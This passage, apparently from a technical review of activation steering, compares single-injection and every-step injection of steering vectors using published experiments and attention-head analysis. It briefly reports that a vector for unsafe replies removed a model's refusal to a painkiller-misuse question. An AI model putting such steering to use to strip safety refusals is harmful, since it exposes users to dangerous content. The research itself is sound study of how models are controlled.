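But under greedy decoding, the text route carries an effect only if the vector changes which token is picked. Suppose the vector raises the probability of "Dear" from 0.10 to 0.40 and lowers that of "Hey" from 0.90 to 0.60. Greedy decoding still picks "Hey", so the text doesn't change at this step. The cached keys and values do change, however, and may change a later token. The text route also does little for properties that the opening doesn't settle, such as the length of a summary.

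### Injecting above the last attention layer

A vector injected after the last attention computation doesn't alter any keys or values at that step, so for the same tokens, the cache is identical with and without it. Injecting the vector only at the first generation step can therefore affect later tokens only by changing the first generated token. This limit would apply to a single injection of Kwon and colleagues' final-layer vectors.

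The text route alone can produce much of a vector's benefit. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector and added it to the last layer's output at every step. It changed token probabilities most at the first generated token, where it promoted the word "To". When they removed the vector and instead appended "To" to each prompt, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector helped less and mainly promoted "Step". With greedy decoding, appending that word worked better than adding the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbed later steps.

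So a single word can improve an entire solution. In the first-token experiment on Gemma4-31B, the opening mattered less in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also a base model, so the text route may matter more in models that have not learned a settled way of answering.

### When an altered position can replace a prompt token

A prompt can influence text generated hundreds of tokens later. If altering an existing position could affect attention in the same way as adding a token to the prompt, that would help explain how a single injection can reach equally far. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) works out when the two changes are equivalent.

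They consider one attention head in one layer. For a position with hidden state h that attends to keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, the head's calculation is:

q = W_Q·h, aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d), output = Σ aᵢvᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Here q is the query, aᵢ the raw attention weight of position i, and d the number of dimensions in a key. One version of the context ends with token t followed by an extra prompt token p. The other ends with t alone, and a vector r is added to its hidden state. The head's output is the same in both if the altered t contributes as much as t and p did together. Two conditions are enough:

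a′ₜ = aₜ + aₚ

v′ₜ = (aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

For example, if t has weight 1 and value 2, and p has weight 3 and value 6, the altered position needs weight 4 and value 5. It then adds 4 × 5 = 20 to the numerator and 4 to the denominator, the same as the two tokens did together (1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 and 1 + 3 = 4).

The difficulty is that a single vector r has to produce both changes, because the key and the value come from the same hidden state. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable r exists if some direction z changes the attention score for this query but leaves the value alone:

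W_V·z = 0 and q·W_K·z ≠ 0

We first choose r to produce the desired value, then add enough of z to bring the weight to its target. This requirement is easy to meet for a single head. In GPT-J, a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and a head's value has only 256, so the hidden state can change along at least 3,840 independent directions without changing the value.

This r is made for one query, and each later token has its own. The match stays exact as long as the new query differs from the original only in directions at right angles to two others: the difference Δk between the keys of p and t, and the key change W_K·r. If keys have 128 dimensions, that leaves 126 or 127 in which the query can move freely. Otherwise the error has an upper limit:

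error ≤ min{ D, D·(2‖Δk‖ + ‖W_K·r‖)·ρ / (4√d) }

D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, and ρ is the distance of the new query from the set of queries that preserve the match. The limit grows in proportion to ρ until it reaches D. It does not depend directly on how many tokens lie between the injection and the new token, so a token 200 steps later can match perfectly even if the next one matches badly, depending on their queries.

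An exact match for a given query is still possible with several prompt tokens, or with the same r injected at several positions, but each additional token can add another key direction along which the query can't move without breaking the match. Zhu and Zhu checked this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's actual attention computation. Errors grew with distance from the matching set and tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or altered positions. Injecting at more positions therefore doesn't necessarily imitate a prompt better.

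The proofs of these results hold constant the hidden states of the context before the intervention, use the same reading state in both calculations, and assume the same continuation. They also leave out positional encoding and normalization. In free generation, an injection changes the states that higher layers receive and soon changes the text as well. The heads of a layer must also share one vector r. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which each head has a vector that works, but no single vector works for both. In another case, the errors of two heads cancel when the layer combines their outputs.

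Researchers also don't build task vectors by this method, which depends on the particular prompt, context and query. For a safety prompt, Zhu and Zhu compared their fitted r with an ordinary steering vector, the difference between average activations on two sets of examples. The two vectors had a positive cosine similarity across the layers tested, which indicates partial alignment. The theorems prove that one altered position can have the same effect as a prompt token in an attention head, but they don't establish how often an averaged vector has that effect.

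### Trading many weak injections for one strong one

Every-step injection adds a small push at many positions. Zhu and Zhu also ask how strong a single injection must be to have the same effect on a head's output. Suppose one version adds λr at every position in a set S, and the other adds βr only at position j, which belongs to S. The matching strength is

β = λ·(Σ aᵢ over S) / aⱼ

Each altered position contributes its added value in proportion to its attention weight. If only one position is altered, its strength β must make up for the weight of all the positions left out. With equal attention on k positions, β = kλ, where λ is the strength at each position when all k are altered. A strength of 0.1 at each of 128 positions therefore corresponds to 12.8 at one.

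When attention is unequal, the strength needed depends on the position. If two positions receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, a single injection needs a strength of 4λ at the first or 1.33λ at the second.

The rule is exact only if r does not change the attention scores. Otherwise the error is at most

(|c|/4)·[D·(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²)·‖W_V·r‖]

where c = q·W_K·r / √d is the change in score from adding r once. The squared terms make this guarantee weakest for extreme trades: in the example, λ² is 0.01 and β² is about 164. Even so, when Zhu and Zhu replaced 128 injections of strength 0.1 by one in OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of those they tried. They calculated it from the model's actual attention weights, which need not be equal.

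Matching a head's output does not guarantee the same behaviour, and a perfect imitation of every-step injection could reproduce its side effects too. In their behavioural tests, Zhu and Zhu instead chose the strength by trial, and a single injection often kept much of the control of continuous steering.

Practical limits on strength agree with the rule only in part. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the highest strength used for each placement, chosen with regard to when the text became corrupted:

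| Positions with the vector | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

As expected, a single prompt position tolerates a much stronger injection than the whole prompt. But all output tokens together tolerate an injection as strong as the last prompt token alone does, so the number of positions can't fully explain the difference.

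High strengths also push the hidden state far outside its normal range. Shih and colleagues examined function vectors in two settings chosen because steering worked well: past tenses in a Qwen model and English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the median difference between the model's own hidden states on prompts with correct and shuffled examples. When scaled down to that length, they had almost no effect.

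The researchers also added function vectors at the usual layer and subtracted them at a higher layer. Subtracting a vector early removed its task-specific effect, so they found no evidence that the model quickly turns the injection into a self-sustaining task state. If that holds generally, later tokens that attend to the cache may be picking up traces of an unusually large disturbance rather than a stored description of the task. However, the tests only examined the answer predicted at the injected position, so they cannot settle what happens at later tokens.

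### Dilution in a growing context

A head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight on new tokens leaves less for earlier ones. Suppose a head attends equally to all positions, starting with a 20-token prompt. The altered position first gets 1/20 of the weight, or 5%. After 200 generated tokens, it gets 1/220, or about 0.45%. The head now passes on an eleventh of the vector's original effect, so by the strength rule the vector would have to be 11 times as strong to compensate.

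Real heads can attend unequally. Because raw weights are exponentials of scores, a position with a moderately higher score can keep its share of attention among many others. If the other 219 positions each have a raw weight of 1, the altered one needs a raw weight of about 11.5 to keep its 5% share, which takes a score only 2.4 higher than theirs. Adding r multiplies the raw weight of its position by exp(q·W_K·r / √d), so the vector itself can produce this higher score. It can also lower the weight, in which case its influence shrinks faster than in the uniform example.

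Intermediate tokens that attended to the altered position hold traces of it in their own cached values, so an attention head that does not attend to that position may still pick up its influence from them. A smaller share of attention also does not always mean a smaller effect on the output, because a slight change can decide between two words that are almost equally likely.

### A whole sentence from one vector

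How much information can a single altered position pass on? Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. For each target sentence x₁ … x_T, they started from a random vector z and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximise

Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

GPT-2's weights stayed fixed. The model then received only a start token and the vector, and generated text greedily. BLEU scored the output against the target sentence by measuring overlapping word sequences, with 100 meaning a perfect match. The target sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia.

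| Where they added the vector | When | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, after attention | Every step | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | First step only | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward network | Every step | 100.0 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward network | First step only | 99.25 |
| Last layer, after attention | Every step | 86.04 |
| Last layer, after the feed-forward network | Every step | 6.29 |
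| Just before the word scores | Every step | 6.72 |

The near-perfect scores for first-step injection are strong evidence that the cache route can carry a lot of information to later tokens. During the optimisation, the model always receives the correct earlier words, whatever the vector is, so a vector at the first position can make the twentieth word more probable only through the cached keys and values. The text alone could not produce these scores, since the first few words of a news sentence rarely determine the rest.

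The last three rows come from injecting the vector at every step, so it can act on each prediction directly, without the cache. Recovery remains fairly good when the vector is injected after the last attention computation, where one feed-forward network still combines the constant vector with a hidden state that changes from word to word. Recovery fails when the vector is injected after that network, where it favours much the same words at every step.

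The method forces one particular sentence into a vector, which is very different from averaging activations over examples. A vector of 768 numbers takes 1,536 bytes at 16-bit precision, more than the 896 bytes Subramani and colleagues estimate for a 128-token sentence stored as plain text. Longer sentences were harder to recover. BLEU fell to 83.29 when the researchers restricted the vector to 384 dimensions, and to 43.43 with 192. Sentences from books were easier to recover than the same sentences with their words shuffled, and random tokens were hardest, so recovery evidently relies on what GPT-2 has already learned about English.

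*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a retrospective, compares this work with an earlier version for LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers. In the LSTM version, the researchers added the vector at every step so that its information would degrade more slowly. The largest LSTM reproduced sentences almost perfectly, and even random sequences of up to about 28 tokens. In the transformer, adding the vector at one layer and one step was enough. The difference makes sense because an LSTM carries everything forward in a state that it rewrites at each token, while a transformer can attend to the original position.

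Subramani also notes that researchers now mostly use such vectors to steer towards a concept or an attribute, whereas the original definition required the model to generate one exact sentence. The recovery results are best read as showing how much one position can hold. They do not measure how much of this capacity an ordinary task vector uses.

### Separating the two routes

In normal generation both routes operate together, but an experimenter can take them apart by running the same tokens through the model with different caches. Suppose she injects a formality vector at the last prompt token and generates 200 tokens. She then processes this text again without the vector, which gives a clean cache for identical words. Finally, she lets the model write an ordinary reply with no vector at all. If m is the probability that the next sentence is formal, then

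cache effect = m(steered text, steered cache) − m(steered text, clean cache)

text effect = m(steered text, clean cache) − m(ordinary text, clean cache)

With invented scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, the total effect is 0.40, of which the cache accounts for 0.10 and the text for 0.30. A fourth combination, ordinary text with a steered cache, would test whether the cache has an effect without steered text.

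The comparison has to leave out the token predicted at the injected position, because the vector acts on it directly and the effect can be large. *VERS* (2026) added vectors at the paragraph breaks of long reasoning answers, then ran 789 of these answers through the model twice, with and without the vectors. The probabilities of the 1% of tokens immediately after a steered break changed by a median factor of 793. The vectors could affect the other tokens only through the cache.

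Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran an experiment that separates the routes. They used a vector for pleasant versus unpleasant states, computed from short first-person passages. Over 12 turns, the model wrote six times about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They injected the vector at every token of the turns about one zone, then switched it off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. They measured the difference in log-probability between the two names.

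In OLMo-2-32B, a stronger positive vector led to more pleasant descriptions and a stronger preference for the steered zone. Part of this preference, the text effect, remained when Berg and Kaiser reprocessed the same conversations without the vector. The preference generally rose more steeply when they used the original cache, and this extra rise is the cache effect. Vectors in random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

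The steered cache can have an effect even when there are no steered words for it to amplify. In a second design, the model wrote all the descriptions without any vector, and the researchers added the vector only while reprocessing the text to build the cache. The effect was of similar size and appeared in five of the seven models tested, all but Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. A negative vector in the cache could even reverse a preference that the words supported.

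With the total strength held constant, concentrating the injection in one turn tended to have a larger effect than spreading it over several. In the base version of OLMo-2-32B, both the cache and text routes were weak. They became much stronger during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This difference may reflect the task as much as the routes, because a base model has little practice in answering such requests. Still, the balance between cache and text may differ between base models and current assistants.

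The experiment differs from first-step injection of a task vector because the vector covered whole turns rather than one token, and the outcome was a single choice rather than a long text. Berg and Kaiser cite a finding by Sauers and colleagues (2026) that short injections can leave emotion-related traces in the activations hundreds of tokens later, but a detectable trace need not change what the model writes. Zhu and Zhu injected at a single position and let the model write long answers, but they acknowledge that their behavioural results cannot show whether the effect persisted through a lasting internal state or through the generated text.

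## Does the effect last or fade when the vector is injected only at the start?

The effect can last or fade. In one experiment, a single injection of an Italian vector produced one Italian word, followed by fluent English. In another, a single injection at the end of the prompt often gave much of the control over safety, sentiment and politeness that researchers got by injecting throughout. So the cache and the generated text can carry an effect forward, but not reliably. The experiments also differ in target property, injection strength, layer, model and how researchers built the vectors.

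### Three schedules on one model

Scalena and colleagues made the most direct comparison for vectors built from in-context examples. They tested first-step, constant and linearly decreasing injection on Mistral 7B Instruct, at strengths from −1 to 4, targeting one property at a time. For language, they machine-translated the answers to 500 English questions into Italian, French, Spanish and Chinese. For safety, they used questions meant to elicit harmful replies. For formality, they used sentences with formal and informal versions. Classifiers scored each output as a whole.

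First-step injection almost never switched the language. Constant injection switched it even at low strength for the three Romance languages, but Chinese needed a higher strength. The decreasing schedule was also effective, and it disturbed fluency less than constant injection at the same initial strength. First-step injection did well on only two targets, safe replies and formal replies, and Mistral gives both without any vector. Only about 20% of its unsteered replies to the safety questions were unsafe. First-step injection was less effective than the other schedules when the target was unsafe or informal text.

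One question asks for two types of desert biome. With Italian examples in its prompt, the model answered "Due tipi di biomi desertici", where *due* means "two". With first-step injection at strength 1, the model also began with "Due" but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate, deserts are characterized by". This answer would have counted as a success if only the first token were scored. But "Due" is also an English word and the question was in English, so the text could continue in either language. With constant or decreasing injection at the same strength, the answer continued in Italian.

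The study's fluency measure is the perplexity of the answer that the model wrote with Italian examples, computed under the steered model without examples, minus the answer's original perplexity. For the desert answer at strength 1, this excess was about 25 with first-step injection and below 3 with constant injection. The Italian answer therefore remained improbable with first-step injection, even though the model received the answer's earlier Italian words at every step and those words could have carried the effect forward. A few very unlikely tokens near the beginning, such as the word after "Due", could account for much of the excess.

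In an example from the safety tests, a single injection also changed how the reply opened but not what followed. Without a vector, Mistral refused to answer a question about misusing a painkiller. After one injection of the vector for unsafe replies, it dropped the refusal and began "To answer your question directly, it is important to note". The classifier still rated the reply safe at every strength from 1 to 4, whereas constant injection made the reply unsafe from strength 1 upwards.

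### One injection on four newer models

Zhu and Zhu reached a more favourable conclusion about brief injections, using the 1.7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3. They built their vectors without in-context demonstrations. For each property, they averaged the final-token hidden states of 100 positive texts and of 100 negative texts, then subtracted one average from the other. The negative texts were harmful, negative in sentiment or impolite.

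They then injected the vector at the last prompt token only, at five positions starting there, or at every position from there to the end. They either added the vector to the hidden state or used COAST, which rotates the hidden state to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the hidden state's length. The tasks were to give safe replies to harmful requests, positive replies to negative inputs, and polite replies to impolite inputs. Replies could be up to 512 tokens long, and a judge model gave each one a single label.

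Zhu and Zhu also measured how much the injection reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. On 50 examples set aside for tuning, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy.

For safety in OLMo 3 7B, a short injection kept most of the control of full steering, and extending it added a little control but reduced accuracy increasingly. Across the four models, injecting at one or five positions often kept much of full steering's control over safety, sentiment and politeness, usually with less loss of accuracy. Five positions generally gave more control than one but reduced accuracy somewhat more. Full steering still gave the strongest control in some settings. In OLMo 3 7B, some injections whose strength declined gradually or adapted to the text gave more control than a short injection, but none consistently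 did better on both control and accuracy. A plain written instruction worked well for sentiment and politeness, while steering worked better for safety.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to synthesise a dangerous drug. After one injection at the last prompt token, the model writes "Sorry" and completes a refusal with no further intervention.

These results show that continuous injection is often unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence about whether the effect fades. Each reply got a single label, so one that opened warmly and ended neutrally might still count as positive. The choice of strengths may also have hurt full steering. Zhu and Zhu tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of a hidden state. If the best strength for full steering lay between 0.1 and 1, every strength they tested was either too weak or too damaging.

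### Injecting just before the verb

Grammar allows a more exact test of position because one can identify the word that carries the property. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the tense and aspect of English sentences. Tense places an event in the past, present or future, and aspect distinguishes, for example, "she drove" from "she was driving" and "she had driven".

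They computed a vector for each category from the hidden states of labelled sentences:

v = C⁺μ / ‖C⁺μ‖

Here μ is the average hidden state for, say, past-tense sentences, C is the covariance of those states, and C⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. Multiplying by C⁺ gives less weight to directions in which those states vary widely.

The main experiment injected the vector at every generation step in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. An output counted as a success if a classifier detected the intended form and the sentence had a verb and no heavy repetition. When the model was free to write any sentence, steering succeeded for tense in 94% of cases in Llama and 96% in Qwen, and for aspect in 66% and 51%. The rates were lower when examples in the prompt called for a different form, ranging from 18% for aspect in both models to 73% for tense in Qwen. These figures use the best layer and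 strength for each task. Even successful steering could change the topic as well as the verb. With the present-tense vector, for example, Llama replaced a sentence about the sun over the ocean with one about a 25-year-old vegan.

To find out where the vector has to be injected, Klerings and colleagues then looked closely at three sentences for each of two tasks. In one task, the prompt shows two sentences, each followed by a copy, and the model has to copy a third. The table gives Llama's output for "It is snowing." with the past-tense vector.

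| Where they injected the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Final prompt token | It is snowing. |
| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token | It is snowing. |

The model predicts "It" from the final prompt token, and both versions of the sentence begin with "It". The tense is determined one step later, when the model predicts "is" or "was" from the hidden state at "It". Injecting the vector at "It" works, but injecting it at "is" comes too late. A single injection can therefore be enough if it is made at the position from which the model predicts the token that expresses the property. Injecting one token earlier, at the final prompt token, failed. The altered position stayed in the cache, but its influence on the next step was too weak to override the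 pattern of copying.

In the second task, the model had to follow examples to rewrite a sentence in another tense or aspect. Injecting the vector into the prompt never worked, but injecting it during generation did. The position tests give a concrete reason why a first-step injection might fail, but they used too few sentences to show how often it does.

### Vectors trained to act from the prompt

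The failures so far involve vectors that nobody designed for a single early injection. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors for exactly this purpose. They inject a vector at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, at one layer, and leave the generated tokens alone. The model's weights stay fixed, while gradient descent adjusts the vector v and its strength α together. In the simpler of two training objectives, the aim is to maximise

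Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; αv at four prompt tokens)

where x is an instruction and y is a response that expresses the target concept. In one example, the concept is biochemical compounds, and the response explains the colours of Christmas in terms of plant pigments.

The objective sums over the whole response, which averages about 100 tokens. As in the sentence-recovery experiments on GPT-2, the vector can make later words more probable only through the cache, so the objective directly favors a vector whose effect lasts.

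Bao and colleagues tested 500 concepts on each of two Gemma 2 models and 100 on Qwen2.5-32B. A judge scored how well each response expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three. They compared their vectors with vectors trained the same way but injected at every position of the prompt and output. The table shows results for the second objective, which also trains the vector to raise the probability of responses with the concept relative to responses without it.

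| Measure | Injection | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, short prompts | Four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| | Every position | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Concept score, long prompts | Four prompt tokens | 0.358 | 0.608 | 1.023 |
| | Every position | 1.424 | 1.348 | 1.276 |
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | Four prompt tokens | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
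| | Every position | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| | None | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |

With short prompts and outputs of up to 128 tokens, the prompt-only vectors scored better overall in all three models. The long-prompt tests used mathematics problems preceded by five worked examples, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and outputs of up to 512. In these tests, the concept largely disappeared from Gemma's responses but remained fairly strong in Qwen's.

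Dilution could explain the drop. The four altered positions make up almost a quarter of a typical 17-token prompt, but only 0.4% of a 1,000-token prompt. However, the long prompts also used arithmetic problems instead of open questions, and they included worked examples whose answers didn't contain the concept. The test can't separate these causes, and it doesn't show whether the concept was missing from the start of the solution or faded along the way.

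Prompt-only injection preserves accuracy better than full-strength steering at every position, but not always better than weaker steering. With the simpler objective, halving the strength of the every-position vectors raised accuracy to 75.2% in Gemma2-9B and 82.0% in Qwen, compared with 68.4% and 78.2% for the prompt-only vectors. Bao and colleagues give no concept scores for these weaker vectors on the mathematics problems, so the higher accuracy may have come with weaker expression of the concept.

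### Default behaviour

Scalena and colleagues found that first-step injection worked when the model would have produced the target anyway. Zhu and Zhu's positive results involve similar targets. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests and to stay courteous and constructive when a user is not, so a small push towards safety, positivity or politeness is in the same direction as their training. The two studies don't contradict each other here, because Scalena and colleagues also found first-step injection adequate for safe replies, and Zhu and Zhu didn't try to make a model rude, negative or unsafe.

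A friendly default also raises the scores of both brief and full steering, which can make a brief injection look more effective than its gain over the unsteered model suggests. But defaults can't be the whole explanation, because altering four prompt tokens was enough to make models do things they wouldn't do by default, like bring up biochemistry when asked about Christmas. Zhu and Zhu also report good control in a test of answer formats, where the requested format appears to go against the models' habits.

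### Strength

In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu found that greater strength partly made up for a shorter injection, as their attention analysis predicts. But Scalena and colleagues measured strength on a very different scale. At strength 1, they add the average difference between the model's activations on opposite kinds of examples, so even strength 4 is only four times a difference that occurs naturally. Zhu and Zhu could choose a vector ten times as long as an average hidden state. If that vector is at right angles to the hidden state, the altered state has a cosine similarity of 10/√101 ≈ 0.995 with the vector, so little of the original direction remains.

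The desert question allows a partial check, because Scalena and colleagues print the first-step outputs at several strengths:

| Target | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | French | French | French |
| Spanish | English | Spanish | Spanish | not printed |
| Italian | English | English | English | English |
| Chinese | English | English | English | not printed |

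On this one question, increasing the injection strength was enough for French and Spanish but never worked for Italian. At strength 3, the model wrote "due deserts and arid deserts", and at strength 4 it dropped "Due" and wrote an ordinary English sentence. Over the full set of questions, first-step injection had almost no effect on the output language at any strength tested, so the French and Spanish successes were not typical.

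Increasing the strength could also weaken the effect. With the vector for informal text, one injection at strength 1 produced "Wanna go somewhere with ya?", while at strength 1.5 the model began "I'd be happy to help you plan a trip!" Differences in strength probably explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Testing this would require running the language task with far stronger single injections than Scalena and colleagues used.

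### Layer and model

A single injection changes more of the cache when it is made at a lower layer. Subtraction tests by Shih and colleagues also support injecting at a low layer. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect survived only if they removed the vector late in the network, from about layer 22 in Qwen and layer 18 in Llama. The vector evidently has to stay in the hidden state through most of the layers to influence even the next token.

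However, the number of altered layers doesn't explain why the Italian vector failed. Scalena and colleagues add their vectors in every layer, so their first-step injection altered more of the cache than an injection at one layer would. Zhu and Zhu instead had the advantage of choosing the best of nine layers for each model and property. Klerings and colleagues also searched for the best layer, but they did so while injecting at every step, and the best layer for repeated injections may not be the best for a single one.

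The choice of model also matters. Scalena and colleagues tested only Mistral 7B, an older model than the four that Zhu and Zhu used. In the long-prompt tests of Bao and colleagues, the concept held up far better in Qwen2.5-32B than in either Gemma model. Size alone doesn't explain the differences across studies, since Zhu and Zhu found brief injection useful even in a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. The Gemma and Qwen models also differ in family and training. No two of these studies used the same task on the same model, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

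### Type of vector

Scalena and colleagues compute a separate vector for each generation step. The first step's vector is the difference between the model's activations at the end of the prompt when it is about to begin an Italian answer and when it is about to begin an English one. This vector may contain more information about how to begin an answer than about how to continue it. That would fit the desert example, where the vector produced the right first word and little else. Zhu and Zhu average hidden states at the end of complete texts, where there is no particular answer to begin, so their vectors are more likely to represent the property in general.

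This explanation is plausible but untested, and there is some evidence against it. Scalena and colleagues found that several of the attention heads with the largest differences stayed the same throughout generation, which suggests that the vectors for different steps have much in common. One could settle the question by injecting their vector for, say, the tenth step at the first step, or by averaging the vectors over all steps.

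The evidence that training makes a difference is better. Bao and colleagues found that their prompt-only vectors pointed in quite different directions from the vectors they trained for every position, with a cosine similarity below 0.25. They conclude that one can't simply inject an ordinary steering vector into the prompt alone. Zhu and Zhu got useful results from something close to that, after choosing the layer and strength for each case. The two findings are compatible if ordinary vectors contain a component that works from the prompt but are far from the best direction for prompt-only injection.

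Nobody trained task vectors built from demonstrations to have a lasting effect. Scalena and colleagues, who ran the only one of these studies to inject them at a single step, found that they had a weak effect for most targets. The success of brief injection with other kinds of vector shows that a lasting effect is possible, but only a direct test can show whether task vectors can produce one.

### Whether one early choice settles the rest

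In these examples, whether the effect lasts depends on how much the first token determines about the rest of the reply. "Sorry" nearly always begins a refusal or an apology, so a vector that produces this word determines most of the reply. "Due" doesn't determine the language, and "It" doesn't determine the tense. The Chinese vector is the clearest case. The answer to the desert question began with "1." under both constant and first-step injection, but it continued in Chinese under constant injection and with "Hot and Dry Deserts" under first-step injection. The first token may have been exactly right in the second case, but the answer could still continue in English because both languages use "1." to begin a list.

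First-step injection should therefore work best when the first token commits the model to the property, which would explain the results for refusals. It should work less well for properties that appear late or have to be renewed in each sentence. Even a committed opening doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply will follow it. Mistral opened with "To answer your question directly", which suggests compliance, but then gave a safe reply, in line with its default.

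Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use a simple equation that helps to separate fading from commitment:

sₜ₊₁ = φ·sₜ + (1 − φ)·b + g·mₜ + noise

Here sₜ measures how well the hidden state at token t matches the desired behaviour, b is its default level, and mₜ is 1 if the vector is injected at that token and 0 otherwise. The gain g is the immediate effect of one injection, and φ (0 ≤ φ < 1) is the share of any deviation from b that carries over to the next token.

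In this model, the effect of a single injection always fades. Its expected size k tokens later is g·φᵏ⁻¹. If φ is 0.9, 39% of the initial effect remains at the tenth token and 0.6% at the fiftieth. If φ is 0.99, 61% remains at the fiftieth. If the vector is injected at every step, the effect builds up towards g/(1 − φ), which is 10g when φ is 0.9 and 100g when φ is 0.99.

Eshraghi and colleagues use the equation to analyse the stability of their method, but it doesn't account for how generated text changes the model's default. Once a model has written a paragraph in Italian, that paragraph is part of the context, so the model now defaults to Italian instead of drifting back towards English by a fixed percentage per token. A property such as cheerfulness may fit the equation better, because a neutral sentence can easily follow a cheerful one.

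Their experiments show that the choice of tokens matters when injections are limited. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity or towards fear or sadness, allowing only a fixed share of tokens to receive the vector. One of their methods makes an injection more likely when the current state, or the recent text, has fallen behind the target. It achieved 89–92% of the effect of full steering on fear and sadness while injecting at about half the tokens. At the smallest share, their two methods achieved two to three times the effect of injecting at random tokens.

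A method that responds to later lapses does well, which suggests that injections after the opening still matter. But it may also do well because it acts early, while the text is still neutral, whereas random selection often misses the first tokens. The comparison can't separate these explanations because none of its selection rules steers only the opening. When steering language, the adaptive rule of Scalena and colleagues lowered the strength once the model had written a few complete words in the target language, which suggests that the model takes several words, not just one token, to commit to a language.

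In very long outputs, renewing the injection at intervals may be safer than injecting only at the start. In the *VERS* experiments, which injected vectors at every paragraph break, the effect did not fade over the course of an answer. The altered cache alone barely changed the probabilities of tokens away from the breaks, so any effect that lasted between injections must have come mainly from the text the model had already written.

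## What happens when the vector is added at every generated token?

With every-step injection, the vector acts directly on each prediction, so its effect is more reliable than when it depends on what attention picks up from one altered position. In Mistral, every-step injection produced whole Italian answers, while first-step injection produced a single Italian word. But every-step injection can also ruin the text, because the vector's effect builds up, continues after it is no longer needed, and often doesn't suit the position that receives it.

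### How the push builds up

Changing one hidden state affects the remaining layers and, through the key-value cache, later tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* argues that these effects compound when researchers repeat the change at every step, so even small changes can cause over-steering. The attention formula gives an idea of how large the build-up can be within one layer.

Suppose a head attends equally to all positions, the prompt has 20 tokens, and the vector is present at the last prompt token and at every generated token. If the vector doesn't change the attention scores, it shifts the head's output by

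shift = α · s · W_V·v

where α is the strength and s is the share of attention that falls on altered positions. At the first step s is 1/20, or 5%. After 200 generated tokens it is 201/220, or 91%, whereas with a single injection it would have dropped to 0.45%. Repetition therefore prevents the dilution that weakens a single injection.

Since s can't exceed 1, the build-up within a layer levels off. But the next layer computes its keys and values from the sum of the direct push and this shift, so the disturbance can still grow from layer to layer. The vector can also draw attention towards the altered positions. If it adds 1 to each of their attention scores, the share of attention left for the other 19 prompt tokens falls from 8.6% to 3.4%, and the model makes less use of the user's question.

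The one-time cache edit in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* avoids repeated pushes:

K* = K + c_K·S_K, V* = V + c_V·S_V

K and V are the cached key and value, c_K and c_V are strengths, and S_K and S_V are average differences between prompts whose worked examples include reasoning and prompts whose examples give only the answer. The model doesn't recompute these cached entries, so an edit in one layer doesn't change the entries in the layers above.

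Across six small models and four reasoning benchmarks, this edit scored higher than activation steering in 19 of 24 comparisons with greedy decoding. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, each method scored higher on three of the six models. The two methods also differ in which layers and quantities they change, so the result is only weak evidence that accumulation causes the damage.

### Pushing text that already has the property

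Once a model has written several words of Italian, it will probably continue in Italian without help. A further push can't make the answer much more Italian, but it can still distort the choice among Italian words. Scalena and colleagues give this as the likely reason why perplexity rises at high strengths. Their outputs for the question about desert biomes, with constant injection of the Italian vector, show the whole range:

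| Strength | Answer | Excess perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | English | 7.5 |
| 1 | Italian | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | Italian | 0.7 |
| 2 | Italian | 0.5 |
| 3 | Italian | 1.3 |
| 4 | Broken Italian | 3.9 |

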